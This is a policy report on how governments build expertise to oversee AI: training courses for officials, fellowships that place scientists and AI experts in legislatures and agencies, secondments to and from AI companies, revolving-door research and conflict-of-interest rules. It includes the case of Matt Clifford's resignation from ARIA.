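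The habit of asking for better evidence carries over more easily to AI oversight. An official who has learned to ask "compared with what?" could ask the same of a developer whose model passed a safety test. Such an official might have asked whether the network in AISI's test of Mythos Preview had any defenders. But none of the three trials measured whether people could read a safety case or find the flaw in an evaluation, so their effect sizes don't show what an AI oversight course would achieve.

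*AI Education as State Capacity* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024) reports an experiment that randomly assigned elite Pakistani officials to AI workshops. The workshops made them more willing to adopt AI and moved funding towards digitisation. Citizens rated their work more highly, particularly on land disputes. Some officials also received training in AI fairness activism, which reduced their willingness to adopt AI, their digitisation funding and citizens' ratings of their work.

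The same researchers had registered a related design three years earlier. *Training Policymakers in AI* (Chen, Mehmood and Naseer, 2021) describes a plan in which 100 officials would hear about AI's benefits, 100 would hear about its dangers and 100 would get no training. The main outcomes were officials' views of AI's benefits and their actual policy decisions. Both designs can show that a course changes what officials want, but a course could easily do that without making them better at judging an AI system, which neither design tests.

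### Why the skills fade

Psychologists use the term "transfer of training" for when people apply what they learned in a course to their jobs and keep applying it. Transfer depends partly on the trainee and on how closely the exercises resemble the work. It also depends on the workplace, above all on whether the job offers a chance to use the skill soon and often. Without practice, people lose what they learned, and they tend to lose skill at mental tasks that demand accuracy, such as checking an AI evaluation, faster than at physical tasks.

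Many officials who take AI courses will have little chance to practice what they learn. A congressional staffer may attend a boot camp in August and not work on an AI bill until spring, and a procurement officer may buy only one AI system a year. Colleagues' experience could partly make up for this, but GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the agencies it reviewed were not yet systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases.

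The lasting effects in the trials are consistent with this. The Pakistani officials were still at the academy when they sat their research methods exam, so they had an early reason to use what they had learned. In Brazil, a mayor only had to act once, because the tax office could then keep sending letters even if the mayor forgot what the talk covered. Courses on AI could have a similarly lasting effect if officials afterwards wrote a checklist or a contract clause that their successors would inherit.

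What officials learn about AI also goes out of date quickly. President Biden signed the AI Training Act six weeks before ChatGPT came out, and its two-year update cycle is slow for this field. The last session of Imperial's 2025 fellowship opened with a lecture on how far reasoning models had advanced since the fellows began nine months earlier. Teachers can reduce the problem by spending less time on what current models can do and more on how tests of models can mislead, which changes more slowly.

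Some courses include practice. gLOCAL Evaluation Week's *Getting Real About Evidence* (2025) describes a 13-week research mentorship that new Pakistani civil servants completed in 2025, and Imperial's projects serve the same purpose. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Learning as infrastructure*, a practitioner credits mixed formats and close ties to administrative work with turning brief training into lasting capability. This fits the theory, but it is one person's experience.

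### Courses from AI companies

AI companies help provide some training for officials. In August 2026 Pakistan launched a course for senior officials with Alibaba Cloud, which sells AI and computing services. The course covers strategy, implementation and governance, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Pakistan launches AI leadership programme for public sector with Alibaba Cloud* (2026). The country's technology ministry is also training 10,000 officials and organising workshops with industry partners (Associated Press of Pakistan's *10,000 govt officials receiving training in AI skills*).

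Universities also invite company leaders to speak. At the 2026 Stanford boot camp, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke at a keynote dinner, and Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, a former Stanford president, spoke on the last evening. The main funding for an earlier boot camp, however, came from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, and HAI's policy director said his division took no corporate money, according to a news summary, Best of AI's *Stanford University just schooled Congress on AI*.

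Speakers from AI companies are worth inviting because they know things about chips and models that few academics do, and because staffers who will regulate an industry ought to meet people who work in it. Omissions from the course are a greater danger than false statements by a speaker. The Pakistani AI experiment suggests that the choice of content can change where public money goes, and a company that sells AI has little reason to teach officials when not to buy it. A government can draw on the speakers' technical knowledge and keep control of the syllabus, for example by having its own staff or a university choose the topics and invite critics of the company to the same session.

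### Are short courses worth it?

Their defenders say that courses are cheap, reach many people and help officials ask specialists better questions.

Short courses often take little of each person's time, but the total can be large. In 2024–25, 161,152 British civil servants, or 39.2% of those eligible, completed a one-hour online class on innovation, according to the Cabinet Office's *OBT2024 Evaluation*. That adds up to nearly 100 years of full-time work. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months, so the same hours would cover almost 300 such reviews, although hardly any of those civil servants could do one. The Cabinet Office's evaluation reports a generally positive impact, based on case studies and on surveys before and after the class. Such surveys can mislead. In the British lottery for evaluation training, confidence rose without a statistically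 significant gain in knowledge.

Short courses do reach officials, but it is easy to overstate how many. By December 2025, two months into "AI for All", 13.2% of HMRC's staff had finished the first part. The figure for the American series counts registrations rather than completions.

The claim about better questions has the most support. The econometrics course made officials more discerning about evidence, which is close to what a government would want from officials who deal with its AI specialists. Nobody appears to have tested this for AI, and the econometrics course required far more than an hour online. A sensible trial would give trained and untrained officials the same flawed safety case and count the flaws each group found.

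Officials and legislators who learn to ask better questions also need someone to answer them. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* reports that ten congressional offices made 79 requests for evidence during the pilot of Crowley and colleagues' matching scheme. Legislators' staff will evidently use experts if somebody puts them in touch, but the experts in that scheme remained outside government and had other jobs to do.

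## Fellowships that place scientists in government

Fellowships place experts in the government offices that need their advice. But the experts stay only temporarily, and whoever pays their salaries may have an interest in the work.

### From application to departure

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society, has run the best-known programme since 1973. Its timetable at USAID, the US foreign aid agency, gives an idea of how long the process takes. For the class that started in September 2021, scientists applied by 1 November 2020, selection committees chose finalists in February and March, and interviews took place in April, according to All Native Managed Services' *Final Monitoring, Evaluation, and Performance Report*. (All Native Managed Services was the contractor that employed the fellows.)

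Fellows get only brief training, which lasts a month for the California legislature's science fellows. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places experts in AI and biotechnology, gives its fellows about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). The fellows already know their science, so the training covers how policy gets made, who shapes it and how to write for those people.

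Horizon's fellows then talk to several possible hosts, and a placement goes ahead only if both sides want it. Some fellows spend a year at a think tank before moving into government. When the fellowship ends, a fellow can go back to a university or company, take another policy job, or stay on if the office has a post.

The nonprofit that runs a scheme usually pays for selection and training, but who pays the salaries varies. USAID paid for everything, including AAAS's selection and training of the fellows, and also supplied desks and a mentor from its own staff. Scientific societies and other donors generally pay for fellows in Congress. According to Politico's October 2023 investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits cover the salaries of fellows in Congress and federal agencies. A senator's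 office can therefore get a full-time scientist at very little cost.

Most Horizon Institute for Public Service fellows earned $105,000 a year in 2023, and recent graduates earned $70,000. For 2027 the institute advertised pay from $78,000 to more than $190,000. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon tries not to pay so much that it attracts people who would later turn down a government salary.

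### Fifty years of AAAS fellows

The AAAS fellowship program began with seven fellows in 1973. Its 2024–25 class had 281, and its alumni network had grown to 4,645, according to AAAS's *Program History*. The National Science Foundation (NSF) has hosted more than 395 fellows since 2000.

The programme has lasted, but its effect on the host offices is harder to judge. USAID hosted 133 fellows between 2018 and 2022. According to the contractor's report, programme managers met each fellow and mentor once a year for about an hour. They asked how satisfied the mentor was and whether the fellow's scientific and policy input was evident in the office's work. Fellows also filled in surveys about what they had learned. The feedback was mostly very positive, but managers also asked at the meeting whether the office wanted another fellow the next year, which gave mentors some reason to answer favourably.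 This feedback can't show whether a fellow changed any decisions, or whether the office could still do the work after the fellow left.

AAAS also surveys its alumni, and reports on its alumni site that 88% gained lasting professional connections, 84% translate scientific content to address complex problems, and 76% went on to advocate for a specific policy. These figures don't measure how many stayed in government. In its announcement of the 2025 class, AAAS (2026) writes that many remain in policy while others go to universities, industry or nonprofits.

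Surveys of this kind tend to make a programme look better than it is. Alumni who left policy are probably less likely to reply, and those who do reply are judging their own influence. "Policy" can also include work at a lobbying firm as well as at a ministry. Self-selection is still the largest problem.

*Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) provides the best available correction for self-selection. It compares fellows with finalists in the same competitions who did not get a placement. The study followed 2,141 people from four American programmes, using public career profiles that covered the ten years before they applied and up to nine years after. It measured how much more the fellows' careers had shifted towards government than the finalists' had.

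In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to hold a government job. The gap narrowed but was still there eight years after the fellowship began. So fellowships seem to bring people into government who would otherwise have gone elsewhere, mostly to universities, professional services and other private firms. However, 57% of the finalists also worked in government at some point afterwards, so a programme that reports the same figure for its alumni might not have brought any additional people into government.

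None of the four programmes in the study was specifically for scientists, and holding a government job does not prove skill. The finalists who missed out may also have differed from the fellows in ways that a career profile does not record. President Trump ended one of the four programmes, the Presidential Management Fellows Program, by executive order in February 2025.

### California's legislature

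California copied the AAAS model in 2009. Alberts (2025), a biochemist who helped start the programme, tells its history with four co-authors. They are insiders, but they are frank about the mistakes.

Some legislators saw scientists as arrogant and narrow-minded and did not want them at all. The California Council on Science and Technology, the nonprofit that runs the programme, made this worse by choosing fellows mainly for their publications and holding interviews that resembled oral exams. It got excellent scientists, but a few struggled in offices where priorities changed daily. The council now scores candidates on leadership potential, communication and collaboration, commitment to the mission, and ability to benefit from the fellowship. Scientific and technical ability comes last, since the written application usually shows it.

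The change makes sense for a legislature, where fellows often cover subjects outside their own field. A legislative fellow mostly needs what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise, which here means enough fluency in a subject to tell when a lobbyist is misusing a study. The same approach would be a poor way to choose someone to run evaluations of frontier models.

California's evaluations addressed a better question than USAID's. For the first decade, outside consultants tried to find out whether fellows' technical advice had affected the approval, improvement or rejection of bills. In a survey of 67 former fellows, 89% reported that their office had changed course after they corrected a technical misunderstanding, and 56% said this happened every week or month. These results are self-reported, and they leave out roughly a third of alumni, since a programme with ten fellows a year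 would have had about 100 by then.

By 2024 the programme had trained 172 fellows. Alberts reports that about 84% of alumni work in policy-related careers, but only 36% work for the state government. The other 48% hold related jobs in Sacramento, the state capital, where they may well be useful to legislators.

The programme's most unusual feature is its funding. It started with a $3.5 million matching grant from the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation. The state then contributed $11.5 million in 2019 and $10 million in each of 2022 and 2023, and the council reached its goal of a $30 million endowment. The endowment pays for up to ten fellows a year, indefinitely. At a typical 4% annual withdrawal, it would yield $1.2 million, or $120,000 for each of ten fellows. Donors still pay for another five to seven fellows. A permanent endowment protects the programme from budget cuts and from dependence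 on any one donor, but the council needed ten years of groundwork to get it and was lucky that the state had a one-time budget surplus.

### The AI schemes

Several newer schemes recruit specifically for technology or AI.

| Scheme | Who pays the fellow | Term | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAS AI cohort in Congress | Foundations, companies and individuals | One year | 6 fellows in the 2025 class |
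| TechCongress | The nonprofit TechCongress | About a year | 15 fellows in 2026 |
| Horizon | Horizon, from donations | One or two years | Over 80 placed by early 2026, and 35 more due that year |
| US Tech Force | The agency | Two years | About 500 at work in November 2026 |
| UK Open-Source AI Fellowship | Meta, through the Alan Turing Institute | 12 months | 5 named fellows, from January 2026 |

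AAAS assembled its AI cohort quickly in 2023. Candidates had two weeks to apply and two more to settle their commitments and move to Washington, yet more than 130 applied, according to the trade site Knowledgespeak, and six were selected. AI experts are evidently willing to spend a year in Congress if they are paid to do so.

TechCongress placed its 16th cohort in 2026, split fairly evenly between the parties. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* mentions AI in the job descriptions of nine of the 15 fellows, always alongside other subjects such as energy, privacy or antitrust. One fellow is helping the House Appropriations Committee keep track of its proceedings. Congress needs generalist technology advisers like these, but few of them are likely to spend much time examining a developer's safety claims.

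Horizon is the largest of the nonprofit schemes for AI. The Horizon Institute for Public Service wrote in a job advertisement that it had placed more than 80 fellows in Congress, federal agencies, the White House and think tanks since 2022, and that it planned to place 35 more in 2026, its largest cohort yet. Every fellow who finished has stayed in policy or public service, according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. That figure should be treated with the same caution as other alumni figures, and in Horizon's case "policy" includes think tanks.

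OPM launched Tech Force in December 2025. Agencies hire its members directly, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). OPM lists 29 partner companies, including OpenAI, xAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Palantir. The companies help with recruitment and technical training, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

In 2026 the delay was inside the agencies. OPM's director told them on 2 June that 1,829 qualified technology candidates were ready to hire (Kupor 2026, *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*). That total included candidates from other programmes, but Alder reported that only about 60 Tech Force members were at work that month. The Energy Department's chief information officer complained that bringing people on board took too long. Another official, Pete Waterman, wrote on LinkedIn that the legal preference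 for veterans had made hiring hard for the programme, and his agency temporarily put him on leave. OPM insists that it will reach its goal of 1,000.

Britain's scheme is the smallest. In July 2025 the government announced a 12-month fellowship with $1 million from Meta, which develops the Llama AI models (*UK’s best AI engineers can apply now to build tech*). The fellows join the Incubator for AI, a team inside DSIT that builds software for the civil service. Six months later, the government named five of the fellows, four from universities and one from the Alan Turing Institute, the national AI institute that administers the grant (*Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*). One project analyses images to help councils prioritise repairs. Another builds AI systems that national security staff can use without an internet connection. The placements are due to end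 around January 2027. Like most of the courses for officials, this scheme is about using AI in government, not overseeing it.

### What the American cuts did to placements

The federal cuts most affected fellowships that agencies funded. The administration dismantled USAID in 2025, which removed a host that had taken dozens of AAAS fellows at a time. That spring, the director of the AAAS fellowship programme wrote that disruption in the government was affecting current fellows, the incoming class and alumni (AAAS, 2025). The U.S. Digital Corps graduated its largest class in July 2026 (Robles, 2026), but all of those fellows had joined under President Biden. The Presidential Innovation Fellows, a government scheme for experienced technologists, continued, and GSA announced a 2026 class of 17 people.

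Newhouse (2026) pointed out in *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook* that OPM's later recruiting drive relied on methods the Biden administration had also used. The drive will not bring back the fellows who left, or what they knew about their offices.

TechCongress and Horizon kept placing people throughout. Donors paid the salaries, and many of their fellows worked in Congress, which the White House does not staff. It is hard to say which advantage mattered more. Outside money does seem to help a fellowship survive a change of government, but it is also the main threat to the fellowship's independence.

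### Who pays, and what they might want

A Politico investigation started the fiercest argument about these schemes. It reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, was funding, through Horizon, more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth, Richard Blumenthal, had proposed a licensing system for AI, and the fellow in his office had come straight from OpenAI.

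Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The organization had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested early in Anthropic, and a senior Open Philanthropy employee sat on Anthropic's board. The organization was also known for its concern that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Critics therefore complained that the fellows would draw Congress's attention to distant dangers and away from present ones, such as bias and misinformation, and that licensing would protect the established companies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest.

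Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship does not pursue policy goals, screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. He later told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refuses money from donors who want to influence specific policies. Open Philanthropy's spokesman said the organization had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, and argued that licensing would cost the largest developers most. One of Anthropic's founders had publicly opposed licensing that June, which does not fit the critics' theory very well, but Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to adopt it.

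Politico established that the fellows were close to the drafting of AI bills, but did not show that any of them had changed a bill to suit their funder, Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy named fellows and their congressional offices on its own website, including an AI fellow, previously at Nvidia, who worked with Senator Martin Heinrich. The Fortune newsletter *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) therefore goes too far in describing the influence as covert.

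The more serious worry is that the scheme may select people who already share the funder's outlook, so the funder has no need to instruct them. Politico found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although the same document said it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. Horizon's later web page on the fellowship no longer had that wording. However, the host offices choose their fellows and can ignore their advice.

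The argument returned in 2025, when the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* linked Horizon fellows to support for export controls on advanced chips. The Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Senator Jim Banks hosted a fellow before introducing a bill on chip exports, but the Examiner could not establish whether the fellow played any part in the bill. A person close to Horizon told the paper that fellows disagree about export controls, and some have published essays against heavy regulation of AI.

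Meta's grant in Britain raises a similar question. The fellows build tools rather than draft laws, and departments choose the problems, but the fellows have to use open-source models. The government's announcement gave Meta's Llama as an example. A company that releases open-source models gains if civil servants get used to them, and officials who depend on a firm's models may be slower to criticise it. The same applies to AAAS's AI cohort, to which Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia contributed.

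### Rules that would help

David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that there should be full disclosure of where fellows come from. The host office could easily publish each fellow's name, last employer, subjects and original funder. Naming the original funder matters because grants can pass through intermediaries. US tax filings record $30.1 million in grants to Horizon in 2022–24, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Of this, $11.8 million came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money for other donors, so the filings don't show the original source of nearly half the total.

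Stretton also wanted to bar congressional fellows from working on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. Applied strictly, this would keep most AI fellows from working on AI, because hardly anyone pays for AI fellows without caring about AI policy. A narrower rule could keep fellows away from decisions that would directly affect the value of a funder's investments. Under that rule, a Horizon fellow in 2023 could have explained to a senator how language models work, but not drafted a licensing bill. Moskovitz had promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy, which removes the motive of personal gain, but his foundation would still have more to spend if Anthropic did well.

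The obvious safeguards for the British fellowship are to let fellows use whichever model suits the job, have them publish their reasons, and keep them out of decisions about buying from Meta or regulating it. Public funding would address the problem more thoroughly, as California's endowment largely does.

### What a fellow leaves behind

The surest way for an office to keep a fellow's knowledge is to hire the fellow. The Senate Commerce Committee hired its first Horizon AI fellow. In California, Laura Shybut went from fellow to chief consultant of the Assembly's energy committee, mentored later fellows for three years and has hosted fellows in her own office for five years. But hiring requires a vacant post, a budget and a legal way to move the fellow into the post, and an office that took a fellow because it had no money for staff may have none of these.

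Overlapping cohorts help even if nobody stays for good. A new fellow needs months to become useful, which is a large part of the term when a post changes hands every year. At USAID, second-year fellows worked alongside first-years, and the orientation had a session in which fellows passed on tips. TechCongress brings back alumni to brief newcomers. Its listed speakers for 2026 include Rahul Hebbar, who had just served with the majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, where one of the new fellows was about to start. Passing on knowledge matters because bills often take longer than fellowships. Two of the American Nuclear Society's fellows, from different years, worked on the ADVANCE Act, a nuclear energy law that Congress passed in 2024, according to the society's *2025 Congressional Fellows reflect on their terms*.

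Written handover costs the least of the three and is the easiest to neglect. USAID's fellows wrote plans and reports, but these mainly tracked the fellow's own goals and progress. A successor instead needs to know which questions are still open, whom to call and why the office rejected an option. For technical work, the successor also needs the code and instructions for running it. The British fellows are due to release their tools as open source, which meets part of this need if someone in government maintains them.

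Fellowships may even delay permanent hiring, since an office with a free expert has less reason to pay for one. Zwetsloot has said that fellowships alone are not a long-term solution and that government needs permanent in-house expertise. The House of Representatives still has little of it. *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is...* (Irwin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 no House member appeared to employ a personal staffer who worked only on AI. Committees have more technical staff, but the majority party hires most of them, so they can lose their jobs after an election. Representative Nate Moran, a Texas Republican, had advertised a fellowship that would make him the first member to recruit someone directly to work only on AI.

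## Secondments from AI companies

A ministry that wants to know how AI companies train and test their models could borrow someone who does that work. But this person, the secondee, is still employed by a company the government oversees and expects to return to it.

### Who pays and who gives the orders

A written agreement between the employer, the ministry and the secondee sets the terms of a secondment. Under the guidance in the Civil Service's *Secondment Agreement*, the secondee normally stays on the employer's payroll and the ministry reimburses the salary, but usually not bonuses. The ministry also pays VAT, because it is in effect buying a service. It can take on a secondee for up to two years without open competition. Because the secondee remains someone else's employee, civil service nationality rules don't apply, but the other pre-appointment checks do.

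The ministry gives the secondee day-to-day instructions. Government Digital and Data's *Digital Secondments Programme Brochure* (2024) describes a similar scheme for digital specialists, in which the host department sets objectives and reviews progress while the secondee keeps in regular contact with the home employer. The secondee has to follow the Civil Service Code and the Official Secrets Act as well as the employer's standards. An engineer from an AI company therefore can't tell the company what the ministry is planning, and probably can't tell the ministry much about the company's unreleased models.

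Secondees must declare any relevant shareholdings and any overlap between their two jobs, but declaring shares does not mean selling them. Because the employment contract continues, share options would normally keep vesting too, unless the agreement stops them. A researcher could spend a year advising on AI rules while holding a stake whose value depends on those rules. The criminal law on insider dealing covers trading on secret information, not advice influenced by a shareholding.

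A secondee's access to files depends on the post. The Civil Service tells applicants that it will check for conflicts with their employer's interests before a placement starts. If a ministry wants to keep a draft rule on frontier models from a secondee whose employer the rule would bind, it needs to say so in the agreement.

### A year at the science department

DSIT, AISI's parent department, brings in outsiders through its Expert Exchange Programme. The programme includes the DSIT Fellowship, which is a secondment despite its name. Fellows in the 2025–26 cohort were to work two to three days a week for 12 months, according to DSIT (2025). Computer Weekly's *DSIT aims to bolster expertise with year-long secondments* reported that the department wanted 25 fellows and that eight of the placements were in AI.

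Applicants for 2026–27 needed an employment contract with a UK employer and a tie to a partner body such as the Royal Society or the trade association techUK. They wrote up to 300 words on their suitability, and host teams chose fellows through "matching conversations". DSIT advertises the scheme to employers as "zero-cost" professional development, but it reimburses them for the fellow's time only up to the equivalent civil service pay band. An AI company that pays more than that would in effect donate the difference. If a company paid an engineer £200,000 and the band stopped at £75,000, DSIT would pay £37,500 for half of the engineer's time and the company would cover the other £62,500.

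DSIT promises employers that a secondment will bring them new networks in the civil service and an employee who understands "how to feed into policy work effectively". These benefits give companies a reason to lend staff, and they would also be useful for lobbying.

Some of the eight AI placements for 2026–27 involve work closely related to oversight. A Frontier AI Fellow in the Government Office for Science was to advise on what current models can do and support AISI-led work on preparing for AI risks. Another fellow was to help with the AI Growth Lab, a proposed scheme for trying out AI products that existing regulation hinders. The team was already preparing legislation for the scheme.

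However, the three past fellows profiled in DSIT's brochure come from University College London, the University of Plymouth and the defence technology company QinetiQ, not from a frontier developer. The Plymouth academic, Asiya Khan, joined a team that assessed AI risks and later moved to AISI in a reorganisation. Her work included developing ways to measure AI harms. The QinetiQ fellow, Andy Harrison, worked on data protection policy.

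A year at two and a half days a week comes to about six months of full-time work. If learning the job takes four full-time months, as in the turnover arithmetic above, only two months of fully useful work remain. A fellow who answers narrow technical questions may need much less time to settle in, but one who has to understand how a bill gets through Whitehall may need the full four months.

### What American law allows

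The Intergovernmental Personnel Act, under which nonprofits pay some fellows' salaries, does not let for-profit companies lend staff to agencies. Congress passed it to strengthen public administration by helping federal, state and local governments share staff. It also covers universities, tribal governments, federally funded research centres and nonprofits that advise or train governments. Excluding companies fits the law's purpose, but it leaves out most of the people who build frontier models.

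Congress has created separate exchanges for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Under the Defense Department's public-private talent exchange, a company's employee can work in the department for three months to two years, renewable up to a total of four years, while the company keeps paying their salary. The company may not recover the salary through its government contracts, and the employee may not see trade secrets or other non-public information that would be commercially valuable to the company.

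Civilian agencies generally have to appoint the person instead, for example as an expert who waives government pay.

Three criminal statutes matter whichever route a secondment takes. Section 208 of the federal criminal code forbids officials to take part personally and substantially in matters that affect their own financial interests. It counts the interests of an outside employer, or of a company with which they are negotiating a job, as their own. The matters covered can include a rule aimed at a small group, such as frontier developers, as well as a contract with one company. Section 209 forbids outside pay for government work, so a secondment needs an exception, and Congress has written several. Section 207 restricts former officials. They may never represent someone else before the government on a specific case, contract or investigation in which they took a substantial part, and senior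 officials may not lobby their old agency for at least a year. A wilful breach of any of the three statutes can bring up to five years in prison.

Britain handles most of the same problems through codes of conduct and the secondment agreement, which are more flexible but much weaker when someone ignores them.

### Officials who go to companies

Governments also second officials to AI companies. An official who spent six months in a developer's testing team would see how engineers choose tests, what they leave out and how they argue over a bad result. The official would then return to a permanent government job, so the government would retain more of this knowledge than it does when a visitor from a company leaves.

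The Civil Service's guidance limits outward secondments to two years unless there is a specific business reason for a longer one. The official must have been hired through open competition, have passed probation and stand to learn something that the civil service can't teach. The ministry normally keeps paying the official's salary, and the company reimburses the ministry. The official remains under civil service rules but must also follow the company's policies.

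The arrangement is weakest when officials are due to return. The ministry undertakes to take them back at their old grade where possible, but declares them surplus if it has no post for them. A company that has just worked with a capable official for a year may well offer them a job at that point. The American defence exchange addresses this by requiring officials to return and serve for twice as long as they were away. Even so, an official who hopes to join the company later has a reason to treat it leniently in the meantime.

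### The case for borrowing from companies

Supporters of secondments argue, and few people dispute, that company staff know things about frontier models that officials don't. This knowledge goes out of date quickly, so a current employee is more useful than someone who left two years ago.

It is less certain that a secondee can pass the knowledge on. Secondees can't share their employer's secrets, but much of what a ministry lacks is not secret. An engineer can explain how to get the most out of a model in a test, or which safety results are easy to produce and mean little. The ministry also needs staff who can follow the explanation. If Cohen and Levinthal are right about absorptive capacity, a ministry with no technical staff would gain the least from a secondee, even though it might feel the most need for one.

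Supporters also expect secondments to build trust. The science minister, Patrick Vallance, described the DSIT Fellowship as a "lasting partnership" between government, academia and business. Personal contacts are useful in an emergency, because a developer that knows who to call may report a problem sooner. But a regulator can trust a company too much, and no data show whether the fellowship has made any company more open.

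Secondments are not always as quick to arrange as claimed. They can skip open competition, and a minister could in principle borrow someone within weeks. But DSIT's deadline for the 2026–27 cohort was 6 May, for placements starting in the autumn. That is no faster than America's fast-track hiring, which takes three to six months.

### The case against

Critics worry most about divided loyalty. By definition, the home employer controls the secondee's next job, and probably the next promotion. Whether this matters depends partly on the assignment. An AI company's employee who helped the Government Office for Science sort patents by topic would have little chance to favour the company. DSIT also sought an adviser on AI and copyright with a background in frontier AI, and the employer of someone with that background may have a great deal to gain from the advice. The critics' argument also assumes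 that people bend their judgement towards a future employer, which is an empirical question.

Government plans can leak to an AI company without anyone copying a document. A secondee who has sat in policy meetings for a year knows which options ministers have ruled out and which officials are undecided. Back at the company, that person can keep every formal promise of confidentiality and still steer colleagues away from arguments that will fail. This would be very hard to prove.

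Secondees can frame an issue as their industry does without acting in bad faith. In advertising the copyright post, DSIT described copyright as "a significant constraint" on training general-purpose AI in the UK. Someone from an AI company would probably find that description natural, while a novelist might say that copyright lets writers earn money from their work. To its credit, DSIT also advertised a post on the same team for an expert from the creative industries. Pairing advisers in this way is cheap and could work elsewhere, for example with an engineer from an AI developer and an academic who finds flaws in developers' tests, provided that both posts are filled.

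### What the revolving-door studies found

Nobody appears to have measured how secondees from AI companies affect policy. The closest evidence is about the revolving door, the movement of people between regulators and the industries they oversee.

The most reassuring study is *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015). It followed the careers of 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Lawyers who hope for a job at a private firm might go easy on its clients, or they might fight harder to show how good they are. The researchers judged effort by results such as the damages the SEC collected and whether it named the chief executive as a defendant. On average, lawyers who later left for private firms had been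 tougher than the others, though there were signs of leniency in parts of the sample.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used a large set of online CVs to trace the careers of American bank regulators. More regulators left for private jobs when the economy was booming, and those with more education stayed for less time. Moves into and out of regulatory jobs both rose when enforcement was intense. This pattern fits better with what the researchers call "regulatory schooling", in which banks hire people because they understand the rules, than with banks rewarding leniency with jobs. If banks were rewarding leniency, one would expect people to leave when enforcement was weak. Regulatory schooling is still a concern because it gives regulators a reason to prefer complicated rules that only they can explain.

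*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found the opposite among US patent examiners, who granted 10% to 20% more patents to firms that later hired them than to other firms. Examiners extended much of this leniency to other firms that might have hired them, and they were most lenient in years when firms were recruiting. Later inventors cited the extra patents less often, which suggests that the examiners had approved weaker applications.

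Differences in the jobs and the research methods help reconcile these results. SEC lawyers show their skill publicly by winning cases, which makes law firms want to hire them. Patent examiners make many small decisions that few outsiders check, and a firm that files patents benefits directly from a generous examiner. Tabakovic and Wollmann could see how an examiner treated a particular firm, whereas Lucca and colleagues compared staff movements with enforcement across whole states, which could hide favours to individual banks.

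Access also has a measurable value. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. The senator's departure did not change their general skills, so clients had been paying for the connection.

A secondee from an AI company who reviews safety claims in private is more like the examiner than the SEC lawyer, because the work involves discretion and outsiders see little of it. The secondee also knows who the next employer will be. The conditions that produced the 10–20% figure are therefore present in AI secondments, although the figure itself can't be applied to them. A ministry can change some of those conditions. For instance, it could publish secondees' technical work under their names, which would let other experts notice if the work was too lenient.

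### Matt Clifford and ARIA

In September 2026, Matt Clifford briefly held posts at a public research agency and an AI company at the same time, though he was not a secondee. He had advised the prime minister on AI and written the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science, much of it related to AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, Anthropic hired him as managing director of international affairs, a job that covers its dealings with governments outside North America. He planned to remain ARIA's chair.

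Officials had known of the plan since 31 July, according to a letter from the science minister (McDonald, 2026). They assessed the conflict of interest under the code for board members of public bodies, and in August agreed terms with the department's interim permanent secretary, its most senior official. Clifford would stay out of decisions that could be seen to benefit Anthropic, and there would be safeguards against his using ARIA's information to help the company.

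Clifford's new job at Anthropic became public on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister that his roles at Anthropic and ARIA created "a clear conflict of interest". In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having him stand aside from particular decisions. Clifford decided on 6 September to resign. He said he didn't want the Anthropic job to distract from ARIA's work, while The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, and both accounts may be true.

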